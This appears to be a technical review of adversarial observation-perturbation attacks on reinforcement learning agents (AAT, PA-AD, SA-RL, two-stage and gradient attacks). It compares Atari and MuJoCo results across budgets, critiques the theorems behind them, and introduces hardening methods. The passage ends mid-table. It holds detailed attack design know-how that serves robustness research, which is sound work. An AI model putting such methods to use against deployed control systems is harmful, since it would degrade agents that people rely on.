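SA-RL, PA-AD and the two-stage attack normally compute each perturbation from the current state alone. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (He, Yu and colleagues, 2026) argues that this makes the attacks weaker, because successive perturbations don't build on each other. The paper's attack, the advantage-based adversarial transformer (AAT), computes each perturbation from the recent history of states, actions and perturbations.

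A transformer learns how much weight to give each earlier item in a sequence. AAT examines the history through three windows, covering 5, 10 and 20 steps, and a learned gate combines the results. The short window is meant to help change the next action, and the longer ones are meant to keep the attack consistent over time.

AAT learns from recordings of earlier attacks:

1. The attacker disturbs the victim, for instance with FGSM or random noise, and records the states, perturbations, actions and rewards.
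2. Two networks learn from the recordings how well each perturbation served the attacker, $Q$, and what the attacker could expect in that situation, $V$. The difference $A = Q - V$ is the advantage of the perturbation.
3. The transformer learns to produce perturbations that make the victim take the recorded actions. It receives the advantage as an extra input, and part of its loss keeps the perturbations small.
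4. During the attack, another network predicts the highest advantage available in the current state, and the transformer produces a perturbation to match.

The extra input lets AAT learn from mediocre recordings. Even if most perturbations in a game failed, a few may have worked, and the transformer can learn to produce perturbations like those.

Estimated advantages can be far too high for perturbations that the recordings barely cover. He and colleagues therefore use a weighted version:

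$$\tilde A = \frac{A}{1 + \lambda |A|}.$$

With $\lambda = 1$, an advantage of 0.1 becomes 0.09, and an advantage of 10 becomes 0.91. The formula limits the influence of extreme estimates but never changes their order, so an overestimated perturbation still ranks above a better one. He and colleagues also give a theorem stating that the weighting improves a lower bound on the attack's performance. One of its conditions is that the weighted estimates are at least as accurate as the originals. This condition is the main point in doubt, since the weighting also distorts large advantages that were correct.

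The table shows four victims' scores in Breakout, averaged over ten runs, when the attackers had full access to the victims' networks. TSGE is another attack that uses a deceptive policy.

| Victim | No attack | FGSM | PA-AD | TSGE | AAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 355.8 | 34.3 | 46.4 | 6.4 | 6.6 |
| A3C | 384.5 | 35.5 | 53.9 | 15.3 | 8.2 |
| TRPO | 415.6 | 34.6 | 48.0 | 25.5 | 6.0 |
| PPO | 426.6 | 40.6 | 65.7 | 34.3 | 6.9 |

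AAT did the most damage to three of the four victims and practically tied with TSGE on the DQN. When the attackers had to prepare their perturbations on a substitute agent, AAT left scores of 20 to 28, compared with 41 to 48 for the next best attack. In Pong, against agents trained to resist attack, another attack did more damage than AAT in 4 of 12 comparisons.

PA-AD did less damage than FGSM in all four rows, but in Sun and colleagues' experiments it beat a one-step FGSM attack against all 13 Atari victims. The two studies used different budgets and victims, and He and colleagues limited the $L_2$ norm instead of $L_\infty$. He and colleagues' PA-AD attackers may also have needed more training or better settings. AAT's lead over PA-AD in this table is weak evidence of how AAT compares with PA-AD at its best.

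It is also unclear whether the correlation between perturbations is what makes AAT strong. If the victim reacts only to the current observation and the attacker sees the full state, a perfect attacker can do equally well without history. History could still help an imperfect attacker learn, supply information that the current observation lacks, or help against a victim with a memory. He and colleagues found that three windows worked better than one, and that their design beat ordinary self-attention. But the additional windows give the network more information and more capacity, so these tests don't isolate the benefit of linking the perturbations.

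In a football game, AAT's effects did look planned. Gradient attacks such as FGSM often made the player lose control of the ball, while AAT tended to make the player pass it to an opponent, which gave the other team a chance to score.

AAT depends heavily on the recorded attacks it learns from. For Seaquest and Q\*bert, He and colleagues grouped the recordings by how much the attack had reduced the reward, with 20,000 episodes in each group. In Seaquest, an unattacked DQN scored 2385. AAT lowered this to 360 when it learned from attacks that had cut the reward by more than 80%, and to 367 when it learned from attacks that had cut it by 50% to 80%. When it learned from random perturbations, which had cut the reward by less than half, the score only fell to 2326. In Q\*bert, learning from random perturbations lowered the DQN's score from 17,891 to 5021, while the best recordings lowered it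 to 237. AAT can improve on the attacks it learns from, but it seems to need some that already work.

### What each attack costs the attacker

| Attack | Knowledge of the victim | Practice or data | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA-RL | Its responses only | Plays against the victim | 2 million steps per attacker in most MuJoCo tasks, 5 million on Ant |
| PA-AD | Its weights | Plays against the victim | The same in MuJoCo, 5 to 10 million frames in Atari |
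| Two-stage | Its weights, in the second stage only | Plays without the victim | 1 million steps per deceptive policy in Atari |
| AAT | Its weights, or those of a substitute | Recordings of earlier attacks | About 20,000 to 35,000 recorded episodes |

The step counts for SA-RL and PA-AD in MuJoCo come from a timing test by Sun and colleagues. On the same type of graphics card, training on Ant took 4.9 hours for SA-RL and 3.8 hours for PA-AD. PA-AD takes extra time for the actor's gradient step, but its director has a smaller output than SA-RL's network when a task has more inputs than actions.

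The published results took more training than a single run. Zhang and colleagues trained their victims for 2 million steps in most tasks, and one SA-RL attacker needs about as much training as its victim. At that length, 100 to 200 attackers would need 200 to 400 million steps. Sun and colleagues chose their strongest PA-AD attacker from 50. On Walker2d, about a fifth of their PA-AD settings brought the return below 2000, compared with one in 216 for SA-RL. An attacker limited to a few runs therefore has much better odds with PA-AD.

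The two-stage attack seems to take the least compute, partly because playing badly is often easier to learn than playing well. In Atari, the deceptive policies trained for 1 million steps, while their victims trained for 10 to 40 million. For MuJoCo, Qiaoben and colleagues report only 1,000 steps. If these were environment steps, they would make up about one full-length episode, which is hardly enough to learn anything, so they may have counted network updates instead.

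The attacker can also reuse a deceptive policy against any victim that performs the same task, at any $\epsilon$, and only has to solve the second stage again. SA-RL and PA-AD attackers learn how one victim responds within one budget, so a new victim or a different $\epsilon$ generally requires new training. However, SA-RL is the only one of the four that can learn from the real victim without having its weights or a substitute for it.

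Speed during the attack matters if the victim acts in real time. SA-RL and AAT need one pass through the attacker's own network for each observation. In Pong, He and colleagues measured 1.6 milliseconds per perturbation for AAT and 5.3 for their multi-step version of FGSM. PA-AD needs a pass through the director and a gradient from the victim, and the two-stage attack with PGD needs ten gradients.

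## How the size of the budget changes which attack is strongest

In a game with two decisions, a larger $\epsilon$ can turn the weakest attack into the strongest. Without an attack, the victim moves right in state $s_0$, which earns nothing and leads to $s_1$. Moving left would end the game with a reward of 6. In $s_1$ the victim collects a reward of 10, but it could also wait, for a reward of 5, or fall, for a reward of −10. All three actions end the game. The attacker needs $\epsilon = 0.10$ to make the victim move left, 0.05 to make it wait and 0.20 to make it fall.

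Assume that an untargeted attack makes the victim take whichever other action needs the smallest perturbation, and that an attack whose target is out of reach leaves the action unchanged. The victim then earns these returns:

| Attack | $\epsilon = 0.07$ | $\epsilon = 0.15$ | $\epsilon = 0.25$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, at every step | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Untargeted, in $s_1$ only | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Worst-action, at every step | 10 | 6 | 6 |
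| Imitation of the deceptive policy | 10 | 10 | −10 |
| Best possible | 5 | 5 | −10 |

With the smallest budget, both untargeted attacks make the victim wait, which is the best any attacker could do. The worst-action attack tries to make the victim move left and then fall, but it can induce neither. The imitating attacker also fails, because the deceptive policy it copies moves right and falls, and the attacker cannot induce the fall.

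With a budget of 0.15, the attacker can force the victim to move left in $s_0$. The untargeted attack at every step forces this move because left is the only alternative there, and the worst-action attack forces it because left is worth 6 and right is worth 10. Both attacks would do more damage if they left the action in $s_0$ unchanged and made the victim wait in $s_1$. The untargeted attack at every step is therefore weaker at 0.15 than at 0.07.

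Once the budget reaches 0.25, an attacker can make the victim fall. The imitating attacker lets the victim move right and then makes it fall. The worst-action attack would also choose a fall in $s_1$, but it never reaches that state because it ends the game in $s_0$.

The attacks can also be compared by the budget they need for a given amount of damage, and which one is strongest then depends on how much damage is required. The untargeted attacks need a budget of 0.05 to bring the return down to 6 or less, the worst-action attack needs 0.10, and imitation needs 0.20. At 0.20, imitation also brings the return below zero, which the other three attacks don't do at any budget.

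The numbers depend on what happens when an attack misses its target. If the victim waited whenever an attack failed to make it fall, imitation would match the best possible attack at all three budgets. MinQ, as Pattanaik and colleagues implemented it, checks the value of every candidate, so at a budget of 0.07 it would find the waiting action and lower the return to 5. At 0.15 it would make the victim go left, and the return would rise to 6. A perfectly trained SA-RL or PA-AD attacker would produce the bottom row.

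### When the harm grows gradually

The same effect is smoother when the victim draws its actions at random. Sun and colleagues prove that for any such victim there is a small game in which MinBest misses the strongest attack. Their proof fixes the attacker's power and then chooses suitable rewards. If we instead fix the rewards and vary the attacker's power, the same argument gives a threshold for that power.

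Suppose the victim goes on with probability 0.6 and otherwise stops, which earns 6. If it goes on, it earns 10 with probability 0.9 and otherwise nothing, so going on is worth 9. The attacker can shift each probability by up to $k$. MinBest lowers the probability of the better action at both decisions, which leaves an expected return of

$$(0.6-k)(9-10k) + (0.4+k)\cdot 6 = 7.8 - 9k + 10k^2.$$

| Largest shift $k$ | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.6 |
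|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return under MinBest | 6.4 | 6.0 | 5.8 | 6.0 |
| Return under the best attack | 6.4 | 6.0 | 4.5 | 3.0 |

MinBest is the strongest attack up to a shift of 0.3. Beyond that, the attack on the second decision makes continuing worth less than 6, so the attacker should push the victim to continue, but MinBest still pushes it to stop. MinBest does the most damage at a shift of 0.45 and less at larger shifts.

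The threshold is where the loss the attacker can cause later, $10k$, equals the difference between the two actions now, 3. An attack that ignores the future can therefore go from right to wrong as the attacker gets stronger.

Sun and colleagues prove a similar result for worst-action attacks. The result covers both the usual version, which takes action values from the victim's own policy, and a version that takes them from the worst policy in the game. That worst policy may rely on later mistakes that the attacker can't induce.

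### What the containment theorem proves

Qiaoben and colleagues argue that targeted attacks are stronger than untargeted ones as a class. Their Theorem 3 states that, with "an appropriate noise level" and a suitable set of target policies, timed untargeted attackers can produce every perturbed policy that full-time untargeted attackers can, and targeted attackers can produce all the policies that either untargeted group can.

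The part about timed attackers holds because they may perturb every step. According to the proof, a targeted attacker with no limit on the noise could produce any policy, including every policy that untargeted attackers produce. This argument does not cover any finite $\epsilon$.

Even with an unlimited perturbation budget, a targeted attacker can't make the victim follow every policy. The attacker can show the victim any observation, but it can't make the victim fall if no observations would lead the victim to do so.

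The containment holds under broader conditions than those in the proof. The targeted class contains the others at every $\epsilon$, as long as the attacker can choose any policy as its target and searches perfectly. If an untargeted attacker can produce a perturbed policy within the budget, a targeted attacker can choose that same policy as its target, and an exact search will find observations that reproduce it.

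This still doesn't make a particular targeted attack stronger. In the two-decision game, a targeted attacker with a budget of 0.07 could aim for "move right, then wait" and lower the return to 5. But it would have to know that the budget is large enough to make the agent wait but too small to make it fall. The two-stage attack always aims for the deceptive policy, so it doesn't benefit when other targeted attacks have better targets.

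### How close the imitation has to be

A second theorem by Qiaoben and colleagues gives a condition under which the two-stage attack beats a rival attack. The condition limits how much the victim's perturbed policy $\pi_h$ may differ from the deceptive policy $\pi^-$:

$$\beta_1 = \max_{s,a} \left| \frac{\pi_h(a|s)}{\pi^-(a|s)} - 1 \right|.$$

If the deceptive policy takes an action with probability 0.50 and the perturbed victim takes it with probability 0.55, the relative difference is 0.1. The largest such difference over all states and actions is $\beta_1$.

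Let $R$ be the expected return, and let $\Delta$ be the gap between the return the rival attack leaves and the return of the deceptive policy. Let $C$ be the largest absolute value, over all states, of the average advantage of the perturbed victim's actions, measured against the deceptive policy. The appendix derives the bound

$$R(\pi_h) - R(\pi^-) \le \frac{C\beta_1}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\sqrt{2}\,\gamma C\sqrt{\beta_1}}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

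The two-stage attack wins if the right-hand side is smaller than $\Delta$. Multiplying by $(1-\gamma)^2$ turns this into a quadratic inequality in $\sqrt{\beta_1}$:

$$C(1-\gamma)\,\beta_1 + \sqrt{2}\,\gamma C\sqrt{\beta_1} - (1-\gamma)^2\Delta < 0.$$

Its solution is

$$\sqrt{\beta_1} < \frac{-\sqrt{2}\,\gamma C + \sqrt{2\gamma^2C^2 + 4C(1-\gamma)^3\Delta}}{2C(1-\gamma)}.$$

The printed condition has $\beta_1$ on the left instead of its square root, and it lacks the factor $C$ in front of $(1-\gamma)^3\Delta$. Both look like algebra slips. Restoring the root makes the condition much stricter, because $\beta_1$ has to be small and the square root of a small number is much larger than the number itself. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $C = 1$ and $\Delta = 100$, the right-hand side of the corrected condition is 0.0071, so $\beta_1$ must be below about 0.00005. If the deceptive policy takes an action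 half the time, the perturbed victim must match that probability to within about 0.00003, and be equally close in every other state.

No DQN victim can meet this condition if the deceptive policy draws its actions at random. The victim puts all its probability on one action, so it gives probability zero to some action that the deceptive policy sometimes takes, and $\beta_1$ is at least 1. The theorem therefore can't explain the two-stage attack's success against DQN agents, the victims against which it came closest to the lowest possible scores.

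Much of the strictness comes from the proof, which treats $C$ as a constant even though $C$ shrinks as the imitation improves. The formula for the change in return gives a simpler bound. Let $\bar A$ be the largest average size, over all states, of the advantages of the deceptive policy's own actions. In every state, the average advantage of the perturbed victim's actions is then at most $\beta_1\bar A$, and adding this up over the episode gives

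$$R(\pi_h) - R(\pi^-) \le \frac{\beta_1\bar A}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\bar A = 1$ and $\Delta = 100$, any $\beta_1$ below 1 is enough. This requirement is much milder, but it still depends on the state where the match is worst. Neither bound gives the $\epsilon$ that achieves it, so an attacker has to run the attack to find out. In the two-decision game, the match is perfect at $\epsilon = 0.25$, where imitation is the best attack. At $\epsilon = 0.15$, the victim collects its reward in $s_1$, which the deceptive policy never does, so $\beta_1$ is infinite and neither bound applies.

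### The Atari comparison

Sun and colleagues ran the largest single comparison on undefended agents, using $L_\infty$ budgets and averaging each score over 1,000 episodes. The "Momentum" column shows Korkmaz's (2020) variant of MinBest, which adds momentum to the gradient search.

| Victim and game | $\epsilon$ | No attack | MinBest | Momentum | MinQ | MaxDiff | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
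| DQN, Boxing | 0.001 | 96 | 53 | 52 | 88 | 95 | 19 |
| DQN, Pong | 0.0002 | 21 | −10 | −14 | 14 | 15 | −21 |
| DQN, RoadRunner | 0.0005 | 46,278 | 17,012 | 15,823 | 5,765 | 36,074 | 0 |
| DQN, Freeway | 0.0003 | 34 | 12 | 12 | 15 | 22 | 9 |
| DQN, Seaquest | 0.0005 | 10,650 | 3,820 | 2,337 | 6,468 | 5,718 | 2,304 |
| DQN, Alien | 0.00075 | 1,623 | 819 | 775 | 938 | 869 | 256 |
| DQN, Tutankham | 0.00075 | 227 | 30 | 26 | 88 | 130 | 0 |
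| A2C, Breakout | 0.0005 | 356 | 86 | 74 | – | 304 | 44 |
| A2C, Seaquest | 0.005 | 1,752 | 356 | 179 | – | 46 | 4 |
| A2C, Pong | 0.0005 | 20 | −4 | −11 | – | 18 | −13 |
| A2C, Alien | 0.001 | 1,615 | 1,062 | 940 | – | 1,482 | 507 |
| A2C, Tutankham | 0.001 | 258 | 139 | 134 | – | 196 | 71 |
| A2C, RoadRunner | 0.002 | 34,367 | 9,198 | 5,410 | – | 31,856 | 2,773 |

PA-AD produced the lowest average in all 13 rows. Its lead over the momentum attack was negligible against the DQN in Seaquest, where the averages differ by 33 points and single episodes varied by more than 800. In most other rows, its lead was large.

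The order of the weaker attacks changes from game to game. MinQ did less damage than MinBest against six of the seven DQN agents, but in RoadRunner it left the agent with a third of the score that MinBest did. MaxDiff did less damage than MinBest in 12 of the 13 rows. The exception is the A2C agent in Seaquest, which also has the largest budget in the table. The larger budget may have helped MaxDiff there, or the game may suit it. The table can't show which, because each agent was attacked at only one budget.

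### When every attack reaches the floor

Once several attacks reach Pong's lowest score of −21, they can't be ranked by score, even if one of them could have reached it with a tenth of the budget.

This seems to have happened in the experiments by Qiaoben and colleagues, who used much larger budgets, measured in the $L_2$ norm. Their formula for a perturbation step contains the factor $\sqrt{n}$, which suggests that the quoted number is a typical change per pixel. The table shows their results for ten-step PGD attacks on a DQN in Pong next to the results of Sun and colleagues.

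| Attack | $L_\infty$ budget of 0.0002 | $L_2$ budget of 0.004 |
|---|---|---|
| MinBest | −10 | −21.0 |
| MinQ | 14 | −19.7 |
| MaxDiff | 15 | −20.9 |
| PA-AD | −21 | – |
| Two-stage | – | −21.0 |

The gap between the best and worst of the three attacks that both studies tested is 25 points with the small budget and 1.3 points with the large one. The studies also used different agents and search methods, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the budget. However, Pong's minimum score of −21 would be enough on its own to close the gap, because no attack can push an agent below it. Qiaoben and colleagues tried four attacks, with two search methods each, against an A2C agent in Pong with a budget of 0.008. Seven of the eight combinations averaged −21.0 and the other averaged −20.8.

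A game's minimum score can also hide how much stronger the best attack is than the others. PA-AD reduced the score to −21 in Pong and to 0 against the DQN agents in RoadRunner and Tutankham, which Sun and colleagues describe as the lowest possible scores. It might have done so with a smaller budget. When $\epsilon$ is small enough, no attack changes the agent's score. The attacks can be ranked only at budgets between these extremes, and that range differs from game to game.

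For simulated robots, the limit on how far an attack can lower the return is less strict and depends on the task. A Hopper episode ends when the robot falls over, so an attack that topples it at once can barely lower the return any further. HalfCheetah's episodes don't end that way, so an attack can keep lowering the return by making the robot run backwards.

### A better search can act like a larger budget

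An attacker who searches badly can't use everything the budget allows. Qiaoben and colleagues ran each attack on their Atari agents with one FGSM step and again with ten steps of PGD, at the same $\epsilon$. These are the average scores of the DQN agents:

| Attack | BeamRider, one step | BeamRider, ten steps | Q\*bert, one step | Q\*bert, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MinQ | 134 | 150 | 193 | 158 |
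| MinBest | 189 | 211 | 275 | 210 |
| MaxDiff | 451 | 526 | 246 | 238 |
| Two-stage | 308 | 7 | 194 | 14 |

With one step, the two-stage attack ranked third of the four in BeamRider and tied with MinQ in Q\*bert. With ten steps, it was by far the strongest in both games. The ranking changed in the same way for the A2C agent in BeamRider. With one step, that agent scored 455 points under the two-stage attack and 208 under the strongest alternative. With ten steps, it scored 188 and 248, respectively.

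This resembles the two-decision game, where imitation has no effect until the attacker can induce the right action, and then has a larger effect than any other attack. It is also good evidence that the ranking of attacks with different aims can change on real agents, although here the quality of the search varies rather than $\epsilon$.

Like the untargeted attack that gets weaker as its budget grows, two attacks on a DQN agent playing Space Invaders did less harm when they took more steps. The agent scored 80 under MinBest with one step and 172 with ten, and its score under MaxDiff rose from 111 to 190. These ten-step scores are not much below the 217 that the agent scored under random noise. The ten-step search is stronger, so it should have moved the agent further from its preferred action.

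Poor PGD settings or chance might also explain some of this, since each average covers only five episodes. In Q\*bert, all four attacks did less damage to the A2C agent with ten steps than with one.

### Two studies of the same robots

The next table combines two sets of results for ordinary PPO agents in MuJoCo. All the attacks have $L_\infty$ budgets, and each average covers 50 episodes. The rows with a PA-AD score come from Sun and colleagues, and the rows with a two-stage score come from Qiaoben and colleagues.

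| Task | $\epsilon$ | MaxDiff | Robust Sarsa | SA-RL | PA-AD | Two-stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.075 | 1410 | 794 | 636 | 160 | – |
| Hopper | 0.07 | 1869 | 2808 | 637 | – | 112 |
| Walker2d | 0.05 | 2869 | 1336 | 1086 | 804 | – |
| Walker2d | 0.15 | 902 | 1299 | 880 | – | −30 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.15 | 1836 | 489 | −660 | −356 | – |
| HalfCheetah | 0.15 | 1799 | 339 | −658 | – | −315 |
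| Ant | 0.15 | 1759 | 268 | −872 | −2580 | – |
| Ant | 0.15 | 1648 | 413 | −493 | – | −841 |

Of SA-RL and PA-AD, the stronger attack on HalfCheetah is the weaker one on Ant at the same budget. If both attacks were trained perfectly, they would do equal damage, so the difference must come from training.

Sun and colleagues attribute PA-AD's lead on Ant to the robot's large observation, which has 111 numbers. HalfCheetah's observation has only 17, which should suit SA-RL better, but Walker2d's also has 17, and PA-AD won there. The SA-RL score may also have benefited from a choice among a larger number of trained attackers.

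HalfCheetah is also the one task where SA-RL beat the two-stage attack, but this is not independent confirmation. The two SA-RL scores, −660 and −658, are so close that both studies probably used the same attacker, and Qiaoben and colleagues took their victims from the models released with the 2021 SA-RL paper.

On Walker2d, a larger budget seems to have reversed which of Robust Sarsa and MaxDiff was stronger. At 0.05, Robust Sarsa did far more damage than MaxDiff. At 0.15, MaxDiff did more damage than Robust Sarsa and almost as much as SA-RL. Walker2d is the only task that the two studies tested at clearly different budgets, and their victim agents seem to have been the same or very similar, with returns of 4472 and 4491 before any attack.

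The Hopper rows cast doubt on the budget as the explanation for the reversal. The budgets there were almost equal, yet Robust Sarsa left a return of 794 in one study and 2808 in the other. Robust Sarsa needs a well-trained value function, and Qiaoben and colleagues may have had a poor one on Hopper. If their value function was also poor on Walker2d, the budget had little to do with the reversal.

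The table gives only a rough idea of how PA-AD compares with the two-stage attack. On HalfCheetah, their scores differ by less than the variation between episodes. On Ant, the agent's return was much lower under PA-AD, but the SA-RL scores also differ between the two studies, so the conditions can't have been identical.

### Sweeps in which one attack leads throughout

The effect of the budget is clearest when $\epsilon$ varies and the victim, task and attacks stay the same. Chen and colleagues made this comparison in 2026 for four attacks on ordinary PPO agents, training four agents per task. The table shows how much each attack lowered the average discounted return, which without an attack was 269.2 on Hopper, 421.5 on HalfCheetah and 278.5 on Walker2d. The "Low value" attack searches for the observation with the lowest estimated state value.

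| Task | $\epsilon$ | Random noise | Low value | MaxDiff | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.05 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 3.3 | 52.0 |
| Hopper | 0.10 | 1.7 | 3.2 | 27.8 | 162.3 |
| Hopper | 0.15 | 5.2 | 8.3 | 83.2 | 168.9 |
| Hopper | 0.20 | 5.5 | 26.7 | 106.4 | 198.5 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.05 | 6.5 | 16.8 | 84.8 | 83.2 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.10 | 38.6 | 54.2 | 196.9 | 253.5 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.15 | 53.2 | 89.3 | 259.4 | 321.2 |
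| HalfCheetah | 0.20 | 99.7 | 141.0 | 304.4 | 399.2 |
| Walker2d | 0.05 | 0.3 | 2.6 | 13.4 | 50.3 |
| Walker2d | 0.10 | 0.8 | 18.0 | 48.6 | 139.0 |
| Walker2d | 0.15 | 10.0 | 31.9 | 81.1 | 162.3 |
| Walker2d | 0.20 | 11.4 | 51.4 | 100.0 | 205.3 |

On Walker2d, the attacks rank in the same order at every budget, but the gaps between them are much wider at larger budgets. PA-AD's lead over MaxDiff grows from 36.9 at $\epsilon = 0.05$ to 81.2 at 0.15, although the ratio of PA-AD's damage to MaxDiff's shrinks from nearly four to two.

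PA-AD leads in 11 of the 12 rows. The exception is HalfCheetah at 0.05, where MaxDiff leads by 1.6, far less than the spread of either result. At this budget, planning ahead gives the attacker no visible advantage in the agent's return. At 0.10, PA-AD lowers the return by 56.6 more than MaxDiff does.

In the sweep, PA-AD also needs a smaller budget than MaxDiff to do similar damage. On Walker2d, it does about as much damage at 0.05 as MaxDiff does at 0.10. On Hopper and Walker2d, it does more damage at 0.10 than MaxDiff does at 0.20. The difference is smaller on HalfCheetah, where PA-AD at 0.10 does about as much damage as MaxDiff at 0.15.

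In Hopper, PA-AD's damage triples as the budget rises from 0.05 to 0.10. Between 0.10 and 0.15, it grows by only 6.6, while MaxDiff's grows by 55.4. PA-AD's lead narrows over that range because it has already done most of the damage it can by 0.10.

Other sweeps also favour one attack throughout. Sun and colleagues varied $\epsilon$ in several environments and report that PA-AD lowered the average reward more than all their baselines throughout. Zhang, Duan and colleagues varied $\epsilon$ on two simulated four-legged robots. They compared STAR, the 2025 attack that learns which inputs to perturb, with DI²-FGSM and with EOT-PGD, which averages gradients over random changes to the input. All three attacks got stronger as $\epsilon$ grew. Across the range, STAR lowered rewards and speeds the most and caused the most falls. Its lead was larger at high budgets, especially on the robot Aliengo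 at $\epsilon = 0.035$.

STAR's growing lead is consistent with PA-AD's shrinking lead on Hopper. At a budget of 0.025, STAR had cut Aliengo's reward by only a third, so a larger budget could still do much more harm.

Eight gradient attacks in the STAR experiments also ranked almost the same by damage on two robots, Aliengo at a budget of 0.025 and ANYmal at 0.1. Only two momentum-based attacks, which had almost equal scores, swapped places. The iterative attacks used 20 steps on both robots. All eight attacks try to push the victim away from its usual actions and differ mainly in how they search, which may be why a different robot and a fourfold budget had so little effect on the order.

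Qiaoben and colleagues make a weaker claim for the two-stage attack. In their Atari sweeps, it left a lower score than the other attacks at most noise levels, but not all. They also report that its lowest score across noise levels was always below the lowest score of any other attack. This pattern would be expected of an attack with a fixed, ambitious target, which may do less damage than other attacks at small budgets and more once the budget is large enough to reach the target. They make a similar claim for MuJoCo, but SA-RL did more damage on HalfCheetah at a budget of 0.15, so the claim for that task must depend on results at other budgets or exclude SA-RL.

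The sweeps are strong evidence that a well-trained PA-AD attacker outperforms simpler attacks on undefended agents over a wide range of budgets. The results from Chen and colleagues are especially convincing because the group did not design PA-AD and used it only to test something else. In the other three studies, the designers of the winning attack ran the comparison and chose the budgets.

The constructed game doesn't contradict these results, since an attacker that learns under the budget can change its plan when the budget changes. Reversals are more likely between attacks with fixed aims, such as MinBest, MinQ and imitation of a deceptive policy. None of the four studies compared PA-AD directly with the two-stage attack, so their sweeps don't show whether which of the two is stronger changes as $\epsilon$ grows.

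### When the attacker has few steps

In all the tables and sweeps above, the attacker can perturb every step. Limiting how many steps the attacker can perturb can also change the ranking of the attacks, even if $\epsilon$ stays the same.

Suppose a walking robot earns 1 for each of 1,000 steps. One attacker makes it walk backwards, which earns −1 on every attacked step, and the robot walks on normally afterwards. Another attacker trips it. This takes 20 attacked steps in a row, during which the robot earns nothing, and then the episode ends. With fewer than 20 steps, the robot recovers and loses no reward. If both attackers start at once, the returns are:

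| Step budget $\Gamma$ | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking backwards | 980 | 800 | −1,000 |
| Tripping | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

Making the robot walk backwards does more damage than tripping it when the attacker has a budget of 10 steps or more than 500, but tripping does more damage with 100. A deceptive policy trained without a step limit would learn to walk backwards, because that earns the lowest return when it controls every step. If an attacker imitates this policy for only 100 steps, the robot still earns a return of 800, whereas tripping it would have reduced the return to zero.

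In the two-decision game, by contrast, a step budget of 1 doesn't weaken the best attacker. The victim moves right without being attacked, so the attacker only has to perturb $s_1$. An untargeted attacker with the same budget that starts in $s_0$ leaves the victim with returns of 10, 6 and 6 at the three values of $\epsilon$. At $\epsilon = 0.07$, it uses its only perturbation on a move it can't change.

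In the same game, an attacker with a total budget can do more damage by concentrating it in one state. If the attacker divides a total of 0.20 equally, it can use 0.10 in each state, and an untargeted attack then sends the victim left, for a return of 6. If it saves the whole 0.20 for $s_1$, it can make the victim fall.

Limits on the number of attacked steps have been studied much less in experiments than limits on $\epsilon$. Qiaoben and colleagues discuss timed attacks in their theory but don't test them. Lin and colleagues found that their timed attack could be as effective as attacking every step while attacking only a quarter of the steps on average. This suggests that raising the step budget above that level made little difference to that attack in their games. They varied the number of steps for one kind of attack and did not compare attacks with different aims under the same step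 limit.

The large negative returns, such as PA-AD's −2580 on Ant, are the results most likely to depend on the attacker having unlimited steps. An attacker limited to a few dozen steps probably couldn't keep the robot moving the wrong way for long enough, and might do better with an attack that makes the robot fall.

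## Whether the ranking holds against agents trained to resist attack

Most victims in these comparisons were trained only to earn reward. Researchers can also harden an agent by training it to withstand false observations, usually within one chosen $\epsilon$. Hardening weakens some attacks much more than others, so it can change which attack is strongest for the same task and budget.

### How training hardens a victim

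One family of methods adds a penalty to the training objective. SA-Reg, from Zhang and colleagues' 2020 paper, penalises the changes in action probabilities that an attacker could cause within the budget:

$$L_{\text{PPO}} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_s\Big[\max_{x' \in B(s)} \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot|x')\big)\Big].$$

Here $L_{\text{PPO}}$ is the ordinary training loss, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. The quantity inside the maximum is MaxDiff's objective, so SA-Reg amounts to training against MaxDiff.

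Radial, from 2021, penalises only harmful changes to the network's output. It computes bounds on how far the allowed observations can move that output and uses them to build a worst-case policy. This policy gives actions with a positive advantage the lowest probability the bounds allow, and actions with a negative advantage the highest. Training then adjusts the victim so that even this policy does well.

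WocaR, from 2022, trains an extra value network on the targets

$$y = r + \gamma \min_{a \in A_{\text{adv}}(s')} Q_{\text{wc}}(s',a),$$

where $A_{\text{adv}}(s')$ contains the actions that an attacker could induce in the next state. Unlike the values behind MinQ and Robust Sarsa, $Q_{\text{wc}}$ assumes that the attack continues, and the victim learns to prefer actions that stay valuable under that assumption.

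A second family trains the victim under attack. ATLA alternates between training an SA-RL attacker against the current victim and training the victim against that attacker. PA-ATLA does the same with a PA-AD attacker.

The penalties work better together than alone, and Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, give a reason. If $J$ is the expected discounted return and $\pi_h$ is the victim's policy under the strongest attack, then

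$$J(\pi) - J(\pi_h) \le -\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s \sim d^\pi,\,a \sim \pi_h}\big[A^\pi(s,a)\big] + \frac{2\gamma \max|A^\pi|}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\mathbb{E}_{s \sim d^\pi}\big[\mathrm{TV}(\pi,\pi_h)\big].$$

The first term corresponds to Radial's penalty. It evaluates the attacked victim's actions, but only in the states the victim visits without an attack. The second term corresponds to SA-Reg's penalty and allows for the other states to which those actions lead. (Andam and colleagues also correct the constant in SA-Reg's original bound. With $\gamma = 0.99$, it rises from 19,802 to 20,000 times the largest reward.)

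Combining the penalties helped most on Walker2d. There, adding SA-Reg to Radial raised the lowest return under three kinds of attack from 543 to 3977, and adding SA-Reg to WocaR raised it from 185 to 4444.

### MaxDiff loses most of its effect

If SA-Reg trains against MaxDiff, it should protect against MaxDiff better than against other attacks. Li, Lv and colleagues (2025) found results consistent with this in *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*. They trained 17 PPO agents per method and report median performance, using $L_\infty$ budgets of 0.075 on Hopper, 0.05 on Walker2d and 0.15 on the other two tasks.

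| Task | Ordinary agent, no attack | Ordinary agent, MaxDiff | SA-Reg agent, no attack | SA-Reg agent, MaxDiff | SA-Reg agent, strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3081 | 1763 | 3518 | 3045 | 1286 (PA-AD) |
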